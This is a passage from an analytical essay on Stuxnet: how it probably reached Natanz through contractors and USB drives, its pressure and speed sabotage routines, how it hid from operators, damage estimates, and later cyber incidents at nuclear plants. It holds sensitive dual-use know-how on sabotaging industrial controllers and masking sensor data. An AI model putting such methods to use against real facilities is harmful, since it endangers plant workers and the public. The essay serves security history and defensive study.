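If Langner's analysis is right, even a pump with its own infected PLC could not have spread Stuxnet to other computers, because an infected controller holds only the payload and none of the code that spreads. A laptop, a USB drive or the project files for the pump's controls could still have come in with a pump, and a newspaper source who wasn't an engineer might have shortened that to "the pump". This is a guess, but it would reconcile the newspaper's account with the code.

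Based on the dates, Van Sabben could have delivered Stuxnet 0.5 or a related version that nobody has recovered, but he died before the versions from June 2009 and later were built.

The report also caused a political argument in the Netherlands, though it has little to do with how the malware crossed the air gap. DutchNews says that the government at the time did not know that a Dutch national had spread the virus, and that several members of parliament called for an investigation. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *The Stuxnet Operation* disputes that the Dutch services acted independently.

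### The versions that spread by themselves

The June 2009 version no longer needed an engineer to open a project file. It could spread from USB drives to ordinary Windows computers, and from one computer to another over a shared network. Two more versions, from March and April 2010, had a more effective way of spreading from USB drives.

These later versions are famous for using zero-days, flaws for which no fix exists when an attacker uses them. ICS-CERT's *Primary Stuxnet Advisory*, from the US government's team for industrial control systems, counts four, plus an older flaw that another worm had already exploited. A timeline in Symantec's *stuxnet dossier* (2011) shows that other malware had used one of the four in November 2008 and that a security magazine had published details of another in April 2009. Both still count as zero-days because Microsoft had not fixed them when Stuxnet used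 them, but the common description of all four as previously unknown is only partly true.

The 2010 versions also carried digital certificates stolen from two hardware companies, which made part of the malware look like legitimate software from those companies. Symantec speculates that someone may have physically entered both companies to steal the certificates, since the two are close together. If so, the attackers needed someone to break into the companies before they needed anyone at Natanz.

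Langner infers that the attackers may have changed their method, although it was so hard to detect, because they had lost the ability to infect the computers of authorized staff directly. He also suggests that other contractors, whom the attackers could not reach, may have installed the equipment that the new version attacked, or that the attackers hoped to find secret nuclear sites. McDonald and colleagues think the change implies that version 0.5 had not fully achieved its goals.

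The inference Langner published in 2013 fits the later story of an agent who died five months before the new version appeared. The fit is suggestive but fairly weak confirmation, because Langner's theory had been public for a decade when the story came out, and the other explanations fit the code just as well.

### The first infected companies

When later versions of Stuxnet infected a computer, they added its name, network and address, along with the time, to a log that they carried to the next computer. A copy recovered in another country could therefore contain a trail back to the first computer infected.

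Symantec gathered 3,280 copies and used the logs to trace about 12,000 infections back to ten starting points in five organizations, all with a presence in Iran. It did not name them. Kaspersky's *Stuxnet* (2014) did, after an analysis of more than 2,000 files. Four of the five were industrial automation companies:

- Foolad Technic, in Isfahan, built control systems for steel and power plants.
- Behpajooh, also in Isfahan, did similar work.
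- Neda Industrial Group was under US sanctions.
- Control-Gostar Jahed had ties to Iran's largest oil, metal and energy businesses.

The fifth company's identity is less certain. Its network name contained "Kala", which could refer to Kala Naft or Kalaye Electric. Kaspersky favors Kalaye Electric, the main manufacturer of Iran's centrifuges.

| Version built | First known infections |
|---|---|
| June 22, 2009 | Foolad Technic (June 23), Behpajooh (June 28), Neda (July 7), Control-Gostar Jahed (July 7 per Kaspersky, July 19 per Symantec) |
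| March 1, 2010 | Behpajooh (March 23) |
| April 14, 2010 | Foolad Technic (April 26), "Kala" (three computers, May 11), Behpajooh (May 13) |

The logs don't record how the malware reached these ten machines. The first infection came about 12 hours after the attackers built the file, and Kaspersky argues that this almost rules out a USB drive, because nobody could have carried one from the attackers to Isfahan so fast. But the attackers could have sent the file over the internet to somebody in Iran, who then copied it onto a drive. Symantec also warns that time zones and wrongly set clocks may distort all these times. Half of the ten infections came 26 days or more after the build, which is ample time for somebody to carry a drive there. Symantec concludes that somebody plugged the same infected USB drive into each of the three "Kala" computers.

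The suppliers could have been useful to the attackers because their staff might carry the malware to the plant and their computers held drawings and plans. Kaspersky notes that Stuxnet collected information about Step 7 projects on the systems it infected, and thinks this may be why the attackers hit Neda, where the infection never left the company's network. Some of these infections may therefore have been meant to gather information about Iranian plants rather than to reach Natanz directly.

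### From the suppliers to the plant

Symantec describes how Stuxnet might have traveled the rest of the way, and labels the account speculation. A contractor or insider, willing or not, brings the malware into the target organization, where it spreads over the local network. Somebody then uses a removable drive to move files to an engineering workstation that is never connected to an untrusted network, and the drive carries the malware too. When the malware finds a workstation running Step 7, it changes the program on the PLC.

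Langner gives much the same account with more confidence. In his view, the attackers avoided the plant's defenses by infecting contractors, whose security was weaker. The contractors then carried their laptops and USB sticks inside and connected them to the most critical systems, "unchallenged by any guards".

This is probably the best explanation of the 2009 and 2010 attacks. Four of the five companies the attackers chose built industrial control systems, and the fifth was probably Iran's main centrifuge maker. The attackers also hit two of the automation companies again with new versions. These choices make little sense unless the attackers were trying to reach the plants those companies served. But this explanation is still an inference from the choice of victims, because no published log shows a copy moving from one of these companies into Natanz.

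Researchers could study only the copies of Stuxnet they found, which biases the record. According to a blog's repost of a news report, *iranian contractor named as stuxnet* (2014), Symantec's Liam O Murchu said that every sample the company had seen originated outside Natanz. This is good evidence that the worldwide outbreak did not begin with a machine at the plant, but poor evidence that no agent ever infected a machine there directly. Symantec would have a copy that started inside Natanz and stayed there only if the Iranians had handed it over.

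So the two rival accounts may both be true, with a recruited insider delivering an early version and unwitting contractors delivering the later ones. The accounts are also similar if van Sabben didn't know what he was carrying. In that case, he knew he was working for an intelligence service but knew no more about the malware than a contractor with an infected laptop. The main difference for a plant is that a background check might have uncovered his link to the AIVD.

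### The escape and the discovery

Langner rejects the popular account that a programming error let Stuxnet escape from Natanz. In that account, an engineer connected a laptop to an infected controller, which infected the laptop, and the engineer later went online. Langner's objection is that an infected controller contains no code that could infect a laptop.

Kaspersky traced a different route, in which the March 2010 infection at Behpajooh reached another network on April 24, most likely that of Mobarakeh Steel, Iran's largest steelmaker. From there the malware spread through thousands of systems in two or three months, and by July it had reached companies in Russia and Belarus. Symantec found that the March 2010 version accounted for 69 percent of the infections the company traced.

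Stuxnet spread over shared networks and removable media rather than by searching the internet for random victims, so it followed business relationships. Langner describes how contractors carried it to their other clients, including some with isolated networks of their own, and how it spread through private connections between offices in different countries. By September 29, 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60 percent of them in Iran. The count includes only computers that could reach the control servers, so it leaves out the air-gapped machines that the attackers cared about most.

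Analysts disagree about whether the attackers expected the spread. Kaspersky says they lost control of Stuxnet because of errors or design flaws. Langner thinks they anticipated and accepted the spread, because infected computers reported their names and addresses back to the attackers' servers. The code partly supports each view. Stuxnet deleted itself from a USB drive after the third infection, which suggests that the attackers tried to limit the spread but did so poorly.

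The trail that Kaspersky published for Stuxnet's escape runs from a supplier to a steelmaker and then abroad, without passing through Natanz. It shows that malware aimed at an isolated plant can escape from the plant's suppliers before it crosses the air gap, or without crossing it at all. The escape is often cited as proof that air gaps leak in both directions, but this trail does not show that. Air gaps surely can leak both ways, since a laptop that carries a file into a plant also carries out whatever it has picked up there.

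VirusBlokAda, a Belarusian antivirus company, reported the malware on June 17, 2010. By then the June 2009 version had been circulating for a year. Microsoft issued a warning on July 16 and fixed the first of the flaws it exploited on August 2. Symantec reported on August 6 that the malware could alter PLCs. On August 22 Symantec noticed that it was no longer receiving reports of new infections from Iran, most likely because the country had blocked traffic to the control servers.

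Even before that, the attackers could not have recalled Stuxnet. Langner says the malware had no way to remove its code from an infected controller. The attackers could have stopped sending new versions, but the ones already inside would have kept running. Press accounts describe a debate about stopping the operation, which ended when a president decided to continue, but Langner argues that there was little to decide.

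### Was the air gap beside the point?

Langner thinks much of the world drew the wrong lesson. He lists the emphasis on air gaps, antivirus software and security patches among the signs that people failed to understand the attack. Stuxnet had just demonstrated how to get past an air gap, so recommending air gaps seemed ignorant to him. He concedes that separating networks is "a good thing per se", but not sufficient.

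The air gap still made the attackers' work much harder. They might have needed only a stolen password to reach a connected plant, but to reach Natanz they needed a carrier for the first version, at least ten separate infections at suppliers for the later ones, and malware that could do its whole job without instructions. More than four years passed between the registration of the first servers and the last known version.

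I find the reply persuasive about the kind of work involved and less so about the amount.

Nobody can compare Natanz with an identical online plant, and not all of those years were spent on crossing the air gap. Langner estimates that well over half of the development cost went into hiding the attack, which the attackers might also have wanted to do at a connected plant.

The air gap may have had a greater effect on the attackers' secrecy. Version 0.5 depended on someone to carry it in, spread very little, and went unrecognized for more than five years. The later versions had to spread to the plant on their own through its suppliers, which required Windows exploits and a wide spread that made them conspicuous. Langner says that the exploits made the new version much easier to identify as malware. A reliable insider let the attackers cross the gap with much less exposure than the later versions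 needed, and that exposure eventually ended the operation.

Langner is right about what a plant should do next, provided it already has an air gap. More separation would not have stopped a contractor who was allowed to bring his laptop to the control cabinet, but better control of that laptop might have. Scanning has limits, though. In 2007 somebody submitted a copy of version 0.5 to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many companies' antivirus engines, and no antivirus company understood what it was at the time. A kiosk at the plant gate with the same engines would presumably have let it through.

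His argument does not justify connecting a plant's controls to an outside network. Attackers could still get in through contractors, and the connection would also let attackers anywhere in the world reach the controls without needing someone to carry malware into the plant.

Some malware may be able to sabotage a plant without crossing its air gap. In April 2026 SecurityWeek reported on Fast16, sabotage malware older than Stuxnet and linked to the cyber conflict between the United States and Iran. It spread by itself and tampered with the results of high-precision calculation software. The report doesn't establish a connection between Fast16 and the delivery of Stuxnet to Natanz. But if the malware corrupts engineers' calculations on an office computer where they design equipment, they may build the error into the plant themselves.

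## What Stuxnet did once inside, and what it took to build

After somebody had carried Stuxnet into Natanz, it had to break centrifuges without making anyone suspect a computer. Iran enriched uranium there in thousands of copies of an old centrifuge, the IR-1, which according to Langner it never managed to run reliably. Iran accepted constant breakages because it could build new centrifuges faster than the old ones crashed, so a few more broken ones would not look strange. The constant breakages have also made Stuxnet's damage hard to measure.

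### A plant that expected breakages

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium in a rotor, a tall, thin cylinder that spins about a thousand times a second. The uranium goes in as a gas, uranium hexafluoride. The spin pushes the heavier molecules toward the wall slightly more than the lighter ones, which contain the isotope that reactors and bombs use. One pipe can then draw off slightly enriched gas and another the remainder. Because one centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, Natanz linked 164 of them into a cascade of 15 stages. Fresh gas entered at the tenth stage, and enriched gas left at one end and depleted gas at the other.

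The gas has to stay at near-vacuum pressure. If the pressure rises, more gas presses on the rotor wall, and at high enough pressure the gas turns solid. Spinning the rotor too fast also increases the load on its wall.

Iran kept these fragile machines running with what Langner calls the Cascade Protection System. Each centrifuge had a vibration sensor and three fast valves. When a rotor began to shake, the valves cut that centrifuge off from the pipes so technicians could replace it while the others kept running. But cutting off several centrifuges in one stage raises the pressure in the rest, so Iran added another valve at every stage to release excess gas into a dump system meant for emergencies. Langner finds no valves in the original Urenco cascade from which the Natanz design descends. Iran had made up for unreliable centrifuges with more automation, which the attackers could reprogram.

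### Raising the pressure

Stuxnet 0.5, the version submitted to a scanning service in 2007, took over the controllers of this protection system. Each controller handled up to six cascades, or 984 centrifuges. McDonald and colleagues reconstructed the attack sequence from the code. The malware first waited roughly a month, until the cascades were running steadily, and then recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings. Next it shut the valves on 110 of the 164 centrifuges in each cascade, but on none in the stage where fresh gas came in, so gas kept arriving with too few places to go. It stopped when the pressure near that stage reached about five times normal or after about two hours, whichever came first. Then it opened most of the cascade's larger valves for a few minutes and went back to waiting.

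In *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group that follows nuclear programs, estimated what a fivefold rise in pressure might do to a rotor. It put the normal pressure at the rotor wall at 20 to 30 torr (the atmosphere is about 760) and the pressure at which the gas turns solid at about 130 torr. A fivefold rise would bring the pressure at the wall to 100 to 150 torr, around the point where the gas solidifies. Solid material on the wall would unbalance or overload the rotor, and either can destroy the machine. If the malware also shut the cascade's outlets, the institute estimated, it could destroy every centrifuge whose own valves stayed open, a third of the cascade. If the stage where fresh gas enters survived, or if the outlets stayed open, the loss would be at most about 30 centrifuges, or 18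 percent of the cascade. These estimates are theoretical and rest partly on preliminary calculations.

Analysts disagree about what some of the valves do. McDonald and colleagues thought one group of valves controlled the flow into and out of each stage. The Langner Group, Langner's consultancy, used footage of a control-room screen to identify the first fifteen valves in that group as the relief valves. If that is right, the attackers also had to keep those valves shut as the pressure rose. Langner tentatively thinks they did this by making the pressure sensors give false readings.

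Langner also doubts that the attackers wanted to destroy hundreds of centrifuges at once. That would have happened if the gas had solidified, and Iranian engineers could have found the cause fairly easily. Because the code monitored the pressure so closely, he concludes that the aim was to strain the rotors so that they would break early, though not necessarily during the attack. The institute also thinks the attack could have damaged many centrifuges without making the operators suspicious. Gradual damage seems the more likely aim, but the cutoff at five times normal pressure is so close to the danger point that a more destructive aim can't be ruled out from the code alone.

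### Changing the speed

The versions built from June 2009 onward attacked the drives that spin the rotors. A device called a frequency converter controls each motor's speed by setting the frequency of its electric current. Symantec's *Stuxnet Breakthrough* found that the payload required converters from at least one of two makers, one based in Finland and the other in Tehran.

Symantec gives the frequencies in its dossier. Multiplying them by 60 gives turns per minute, which is how Langner reports them.

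| Phase | Frequency | Turns per minute | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running, as the attackers expected it | 807 to 1,210 Hz | 48,420 to 72,600 | about 13 days before the first attack |
| First attack | 1,410 Hz | 84,600 | 15 minutes |
| Normal running again | 807 to 1,210 Hz | 48,420 to 72,600 | about 27 days |
| Second attack | 2 Hz, then 1,064 Hz | 120, then 63,840 | 50 minutes |

The two attacks then alternated, with about 27 days between them.

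Accounts of Stuxnet often give 1,064 Hz as the normal speed of the IR-1. Symantec's dossier gives that figure only as the speed to which the malware returned the rotors after nearly stopping them. A. Q. Khan gave the full speed as 63,000 turns a minute, or 1,050 Hz, in his 2004 confession. The two figures differ by little more than 1 percent, so 1,064 Hz is a fair approximation. All the attack speeds come from commands in the code, so the rotors may have actually turned at different speeds.

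Spinning a rotor puts stress on its wall, and that stress rises with the square of the speed. Going from 1,064 to 1,410 Hz increases the speed by about a third and the stress by about three-quarters. Langner still thinks the first attack probably left many centrifuges intact, because the malware switched to a different method a month later. The slowdown did its damage by taking the rotor through certain critical speeds, at which it vibrates and can break. An IR-1 normally runs above these speeds, so it has to pass through them on the way down and again on the way up.

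The Cascade Protection System was still working during these attacks and would have cut off each rotor that broke. The attackers already had code that could have disabled it, and Langner takes their decision not to use it as further evidence that they did not want to wreck the plant all at once. A system that reacts to a shaking rotor can protect the neighboring centrifuges, but it may well be too late to save the one that is shaking. The attackers therefore met the fourth requirement, an effect that safety systems do not stop, by taking over the protection system in the first version and by doing damage that it could only contain in the later ones.

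### Why the screens looked normal

In the pressure attack, the malware sat between the sensors and the plant's own control program. It played the 21-second recording in a loop, and the control program kept working from the false readings. The control-room screens showed the same recording, which contained nothing to trigger the software alarms that relied on it.

Langner, whose TED talk made the replay famous, says that the speed attack did not use a recording, though many accounts say it did. This routine suspended the plant's control program for up to an hour. Any screen that displayed rotor speeds would have read them from the controller's memory, which the suspended program was no longer updating, so it would have kept showing the last normal value. Rotor speed hardly changes in normal operation, so nobody would have found a constant number odd.

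Stuxnet also hid its changes to the controller's program, so engineers who inspected the program from an infected workstation would have seen nothing wrong.

But the malware could falsify only data that passed through the equipment it controlled. Langner points out that anyone in the cascade hall who took off their ear protection could have heard 164 centrifuges slow almost to a stop and speed up again. Experienced engineers could also have found the suspended program with ordinary diagnostic tools if they had had a reason to wonder about rotor speeds. A separate speed sensor that bypassed the controller and had its own display would probably have given them one.

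### Working without a live link

The air gap kept the attackers from shutting a few valves, watching the pressure and adjusting. As Symantec explains, they put everything the sabotage required into the malware, including which equipment to attack, when to start, how far to go and when to stop.

Stuxnet 0.5 checked for the module names used at Natanz and compared the numbering of the centrifuges with a built-in list of how many belonged in each of the 15 stages. It then scored up to 18 cascades on their configuration and attacked the six with the highest scores. If an engineer loaded a new program onto the controller, the malware repeated the whole check.

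This precision made the attack fragile. Langner calls the pressure routine so over-engineered that a slight oversight, or any change in the plant's configuration, could have left it with no effect or, at worst, crashed a controller and alerted the Iranians. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges and stages in its cascades, which would have made the routine useless. Without a live link through which to notice the change and adapt, the attackers would have had to learn of it some other way and then get a corrected file carried in.

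The speed routine was about a tenth as complex as the pressure routine and required much less knowledge of the plant. The discovery of version 0.5 showed that the pressure routine came first. Before then, Symantec had thought in 2011 that the disabled copy of the pressure routine in later versions looked unfinished, and Langner had assumed that the attackers started with the simple attack and worked up to the complicated one. Nobody outside the operation knows why the attackers simplified, but a crude payload that still works after the plant changes has obvious advantages for attackers who can't see the plant.

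IAEA inspectors reported every few months on the centrifuges at Natanz, and the Institute for Science and International Security published analyses of the numbers. The attackers, like anyone else, could therefore see roughly how many centrifuges were running, though not why the others had stopped.

### Plant data, a test cascade and the programmers

Whoever supplied the plant data knew Natanz extremely well. It is uncertain how they got the data. Symantec suggests that an insider may have stolen the design documents, or that an early version of Stuxnet or other malware may have collected them, but says this is speculation.

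Some of the information was public. Langner reconstructed much of the plant's design, which he had expected to be top secret, from Iranian television footage and from official photographs of a presidential tour in 2008, which showed the screens of the protection system. His job was much easier than the attackers', because he could work out what to look for from their finished malware. The 2008 photographs also came too late to help build version 0.5, which was in circulation by November 2007.

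The evidence for a test facility is indirect. Langner argues that nobody could have expected malware this complex to work without thorough testing, and that the tests must have used a working IR-1 cascade filled with real uranium hexafluoride, because both attacks affect empty centrifuges quite differently. This is convincing for the pressure attack, which makes no sense without gas. How large the facility had to be is less clear. A handful of centrifuges might be enough to test what a change of speed does to a rotor, but testing the pressure across 15 stages probably requires something close to a full cascade. Symantec claims only that the attackers would have needed a copy of the control equipment to test their code.

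Symantec also estimates that the work may have taken five to ten core developers about six months, along with many others such as testers and managers. That is only two and a half to five person-years of core programming, and Symantec labels this estimate as speculation too. It is probably too low for the whole operation, because Symantec made it two years before announcing the discovery of version 0.5. McDonald and colleagues found that the early and late versions were based mainly on two bodies of code, different enough to suggest separate teams.

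Langner's estimate that hiding the attack took well over half of the development cost does not include a total. *More on Stuxnet* (Schneier, 2013) quotes a version of the passage in which Langner adds that most of the cost of hiding it went on the pressure attack and its test cascade. Langner inferred this from the code and did not have the attackers' accounts, so the estimate is an expert's guess.

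These guesses at least agree on what was difficult. Langner says that developing Stuxnet took a state's resources, especially for gathering intelligence, getting the malware in and testing it. The attack on the controllers used legitimate features of the Siemens products rather than secret flaws. The hard part for the attackers was knowing what a cascade would do when a valve closed, and an AI agent that tries to cause physical effects has the same problem.

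Langner doesn't think imitators would need as much. They could skip the disguise, and they could attack power stations or factories that use standard equipment, where the same research would work against many targets. He may be right about ordinary infrastructure, but his argument is weaker for an isolated nuclear plant. An attacker who doesn't care about being caught would still have to get across the air gap there, and might have only one chance to get the payload right.

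### About a thousand centrifuges

The usual estimate of the damage, about 1,000 centrifuges, comes from *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010), a preliminary assessment for the Institute for Science and International Security. The paper reported that Iran had removed and replaced about that many IR-1 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than its usual rate of breakage would explain, and that Stuxnet *could* have caused this.

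Zetter's *An Unprecedented Look at Stuxnet, the World's First Digital Weapon* gives a different series, the number of centrifuges actually enriching uranium. That number also fell by about 1,000, so the two series are easy to confuse.

| Date | Enriching (Zetter) | Installed |
|---|---|---|
| June 2009 | 4,920 | 7,052 (Zetter) |
| August 2009 | 4,592 | |
| November 2009 | 3,936 | 8,692 (Christian Science Monitor) |
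| February 2010 | | about 1,000 of these removed (Christian Science Monitor) |

(Zetter's text has 4,092 for June, apparently a slip, since her later figures only add up from 4,920.)

Each number in the "enriching" column is a multiple of 164, the number of centrifuges in a cascade, so the column counts whole cascades in use. The 984 centrifuges that stopped enriching between June and November made up six cascades. Iran could have taken a whole cascade out of service because of trouble in part of it, so the column can't show how many machines broke. The drop in installed centrifuges that the Christian Science Monitor reported from the IAEA's counts is better evidence of breakage, because Iran had little reason to remove working machines. That drop came later, between November 2009 and February 2010, and amounted to more than a tenth of the plant's centrifuges.

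The timing fits the speed attack reasonably well. The new version infected the first suppliers in late June and early July 2009, and it then needed about two weeks at the plant before it acted. Zetter says it is unknown whether the decline up to August came from this version alone or partly from lingering effects of the earlier one. The target also fits, because the institute found that the frequencies in the code correspond to the IR-1, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Stuxnet likely took out 1000 Iranian nuclear fuel centrifuges*.

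Iran admitted to some damage. *A Fierce Domain*, a history of cyber conflict, quotes an official statement that the attackers had made problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges". The Jerusalem Post's *Stuxnet may have destroyed 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz* reports that Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's nuclear agency, said in late 2010 that Westerners had sent a virus to the country's nuclear sites "one year and several months ago", which points to the middle of 2009. Iran had reason both to play down its losses and to blame foreigners for its own bad centrifuges, so these statements are better evidence that malware arrived than of how much damage it did.

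The effect of the pressure attack is even less certain. The Institute for Science and International Security noted that up to 20 percent of centrifuges crashed when the plant first started running, close to its estimate of 18 percent for an attack that spared the stage where fresh gas enters. It also found signs of wasted gas in 2007 and again from late 2008 into 2009, when output per centrifuge also fell. The institute warned that poor operation could explain the crashes just as well, and called its conclusion preliminary. The match between 18 and 20 percent is probably weak evidence of an attack, because Iran ran these machines badly even without sabotage.

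In November 2010 the IAEA reported that enrichment at Natanz had stopped for a time. Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010), in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report*, called the halt mysterious and raised Stuxnet as a possible cause. But Stuxnet had been public knowledge for months, so Iran might have stopped the plant to clean its computers.

Stuxnet most likely broke several hundred centrifuges or more, mainly through the speed attack. Nobody has published evidence that would prove this, such as an infected controller from the plant or an Iranian investigation. Langner himself says the problems at Natanz in 2009 could in theory have had a completely different cause.

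### Did it delay Iran?

Langner estimates that Stuxnet set Iran back two years. *The troubling Stuxnet effect*, an opinion piece in the Christian Science Monitor, says Stuxnet played an important part in delaying enrichment long enough for diplomats to negotiate the nuclear deal. But Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, calls the evidence of its impact "circumstantial and inconclusive" and concludes that the 2009 version was neither very effective nor well timed, and may even have helped Iran.

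Her case rests on IAEA data. Firstpost's *Stuxnet virus strengthened Iranian nuclear programme* reports her finding that the number of operating centrifuges at Natanz grew steadily after the attack. Iran was not about to make weapons-grade material in 2009 or 2010, so delaying the program then was worth little, and the attack used up a method that might have mattered more later. Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?* quotes her argument that Iran became more careful about protecting its plants, and that its program could progress quietly because the world believed it had suffered a major setback.

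Much of this disagreement is about the baseline for comparison. Barzashka compares Iran's program with its own past and finds growth. Those who credit Stuxnet with a delay compare it with how the program would have grown without the attack, which would presumably have been faster. Barzashka concedes this possibility ("Perhaps growth could have occurred at an even faster rate"). Nobody can observe how fast the program would have grown without Stuxnet, so the size of the delay depends on assumptions about that rate.

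In February 2011, the Institute for Science and International Security concluded that Stuxnet had delayed the centrifuge program at Natanz in 2010 and helped slow its expansion, but had not delayed the buildup of low-enriched uranium, Dawn reported. According to the Iran Times, the institute also thought Iran might have materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 IR-1 centrifuges. Iran would already have used up about 11,000 of those, with 9,000 in place, perhaps 1,000 lost to ordinary breakage and 1,000 lost to Stuxnet. If so, the centrifuges lost to Stuxnet were a significant share of what Iran could still build.

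The stock of enriched uranium kept rising, from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, according to the Cato Institute, an American think tank. *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz* (Albright and Walrond, 2011) found that monthly output had risen to about 150 kilograms, but the number of centrifuges needed to produce it had risen disproportionately. Damage from Stuxnet might be part of the reason, as might the centrifuges' age and poor quality.

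Langner's estimate of a two-year delay is hard to reconcile with his own figures. He reports that in the summer of 2010 Iran was operating about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in stock, so it could have replaced 1,000 lost centrifuges five times over. A two-year delay would have to come mostly from engineers looking for a fault in the wrong place. He thinks the attackers wanted to exhaust the engineers in this way, but he doesn't show how much time the engineers lost.

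In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare*, Lindsay (2013) concludes that Stuxnet produced at best "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate" (quoted by the Cato Institute). A temporary slow-down fits the evidence better than either a two-year setback or none, and it seems more likely to have lasted months than years. Such a short delay also makes the diplomatic argument doubtful, because Iran did not accept even an interim freeze until November 2013.

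Lindsay argues from the same facts that cyberattacks are harder, and defense more feasible, than people generally suppose, because such weapons are so complex to build, and that cyberattacks slightly favor strong states over weak ones. The institute likewise took the limited damage as a sign that destroying centrifuges this way is harder than commonly believed. Langner would object that the attackers held back on purpose, in which case limited damage is poor evidence of limited ability. According to its description, Lindsay's later talk at the Hertie School treats Stuxnet as one part of two decades of covert campaigns, which makes its separate effect even harder to isolate.

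### How far one case reaches

Natanz shows that a state with years to prepare and people with access to an isolated plant can get sabotage malware onto the plant's controllers and very probably damage its equipment. It doesn't show how often such attacks succeed. Researchers recognized version 0.5 only after the later versions had spread far outside the plant. An attack that reached an isolated network and failed quietly might leave nothing for outsiders to find, so there may have been no other such attempts or dozens of them.

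Stuxnet also does not show that attackers could defeat a reactor's safety systems in the same way. *After Stuxnet* (Van Dine 2017) warns that cyberattacks on nuclear facilities could have far more serious consequences than those at Natanz. An attack on a reactor could indeed be worse, because an enrichment plant has no hot reactor fuel to melt. But the protection system at Natanz existed largely to keep unreliable machines in production, and it ran on industrial controllers that an infected workstation could reprogram. A hardwired reactor trip has no program to replace. Reactors are more comparable to Natanz if their protection runs on software, or if their cooling depends on ordinary controllers for hours after shutdown. Even then, an attacker would have to know the reactor about as well as Stuxnet's developers knew the centrifuge cascades.

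## Other cyber incidents at nuclear sites

Stuxnet is the only publicly known sabotage malware to have reached the controllers of a nuclear facility. Other publicly known incidents were milder, and two of the most useful to study involved no known attacker. A worm that spread at random, a routine software update and infected USB drives have all caused problems in plant systems, and intruders have stolen files from nuclear companies' office systems.

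| Site and year | How it arrived | What it reached | Did isolation stop it? | Effect on the plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davis-Besse, US, 2003 | Worm, over a consultant's line that bypassed the firewall | Office network, then plant network | No, the two networks had a link | Safety display and process computer out for hours; reactor already shut down |
| Browns Ferry 3, US, 2006 | Excess traffic, apparently a fault inside the plant | Plant control network | Not tested | Two pumps stopped; operators shut the reactor down |
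| Hatch 2, US, 2008 | Software update on an office computer | Control system, over a two-way link | No | Water supply to the reactor lost; automatic shutdown |
| Korea Hydro and Nuclear Power, 2014 | Malicious emails and stolen files | Office computers | Yes, by the company's account | None |
| Gundremmingen, Germany, 2016 | Probably USB drives | Computer used with fuel-handling equipment | Did not keep the malware out, but denied it an internet link | None reported |
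| Kudankulam, India, 2019 | Spying malware, route unpublished | Office computer | Yes, by the operator's account | None reported |
| Sellafield, UK, 2019–2023 | Security failings, no confirmed intrusion | Office IT left exposed | Not tested | None; the company pleaded guilty and paid a fine |
| National Centre for Nuclear Research, Poland, 2026 | Attempted intrusion into office IT | Nothing, by the centre's account | Not tested | None; reactor stayed at full power |

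The table leaves out a British power plant that Iranian hackers reportedly shut down for four days in 2026. PCh24.pl's *Irańscy hakerzy zaatakowali. Zamknęli na cztery dni brytyjską elektrownię* (2026), which relays a Daily Telegraph story, says officials would not name the plant, and press reports did not describe it as nuclear.

### A worm at Davis-Besse

On January 25, 2003, a worm later known as Slammer spread across the internet by attacking Microsoft's SQL Server database software. Its targets were random, and one of the machines it infected belonged to a consultant's company that supplied software to FirstEnergy Nuclear, the operator of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio.

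The NRC (2003) described the worm's route in an information notice, a bulletin it sends to warn other plants. FirstEnergy's firewall blocked the type of traffic the worm used, but the consultant's T1 line, a leased data connection, joined the corporate network behind the firewall. The worm came in over that line, spread through the corporate network and crossed into the plant network.

Its traffic then slowed the plant's network until the computers could no longer communicate. By 4:50 p.m. the plant had lost its Safety Parameter Display System, which shows operators the most important readings on the reactor's condition, and by 5:13 p.m. it had lost its process computer. The display was out for 4 hours 50 minutes and the process computer for 6 hours 9 minutes. The NRC says the losses burdened the operators, but it did not rate the event as significant because the control and protection functions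 still worked.

Luckily, the worm struck while the plant was offline. According to SecurityFocus' *Slammer worm crashed Ohio nuke plant network* (2003), the reactor had been shut down since February 2002, when workers found a 6-by-5-inch hole in its head. The display also had an analog backup that the worm could not affect. So the incident provides little evidence of how a crew would cope with blank screens while running a reactor at full power.

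Davis-Besse had no air gap, but its safety equipment was separate from its other systems. According to an NRC press release, NRC (2003), NRC regulations required safety-related systems to be isolated or to have only a send-only link to other systems. The Slammer worm did not breach that separation, but this was a weak test because Slammer could infect only machines with one company's database software. It might not have infected the safety equipment even with an open path to it.

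FirstEnergy had two chances to prevent the infection. In February 2002 the NRC had issued an order alerting plants to outside connections that bypass their protection. The company's IT staff dealt with the order but did not tell the engineers who maintained the plant's computers about it. Those engineers also didn't know that Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw six months before the worm appeared. Afterwards the company put a firewall between the corporate and plant networks, began to document every external connection and set up a process for reviewing security fixes.

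### Two shutdowns with no known attacker

On August 19, 2006, both recirculation pumps on Unit 3 of the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama stopped. These pumps drive water through the core of a boiling-water reactor. If they stop suddenly, the reactor is left with high power and low flow, and it can become unstable. The operators shut it down by hand, as the plant's procedures required.

The cause was too much traffic on the plant's internal network. Every device on such a network must spend time reading each broadcast message, even those meant for other devices, and a flood of messages can make a device freeze (NRC, 2007). The controllers of the pumps' variable frequency drives had frozen, and a PLC that ran part of the water-purification system had failed at the same moment. Stuxnet's later versions attacked the same general type of device as the pump drive controllers at Natanz. Tests at the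 plant confirmed that heavy traffic could freeze the pump controllers and that the existing network was fast enough to carry that much traffic.

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which runs the plant, never identified the source of the traffic. The PLC may have malfunctioned and flooded the network, or some other source may have overwhelmed both the PLC and the pump controllers. The NRC's account doesn't suggest sabotage, although it can't be strictly ruled out while the source is unknown.

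A TVA spokesman told The Register (2007) that the Browns Ferry control network "is not connected to the network outside the plant". If he was right, the plant had the separation that an air gap is supposed to provide, but this didn't prevent the incident because the trouble started inside. An attacker already on that network who wanted only to stop the pumps would have needed to know much less about the plant than Stuxnet's developers knew about Natanz. However, the attack would have been obvious and would probably have ended in the same orderly shutdown.

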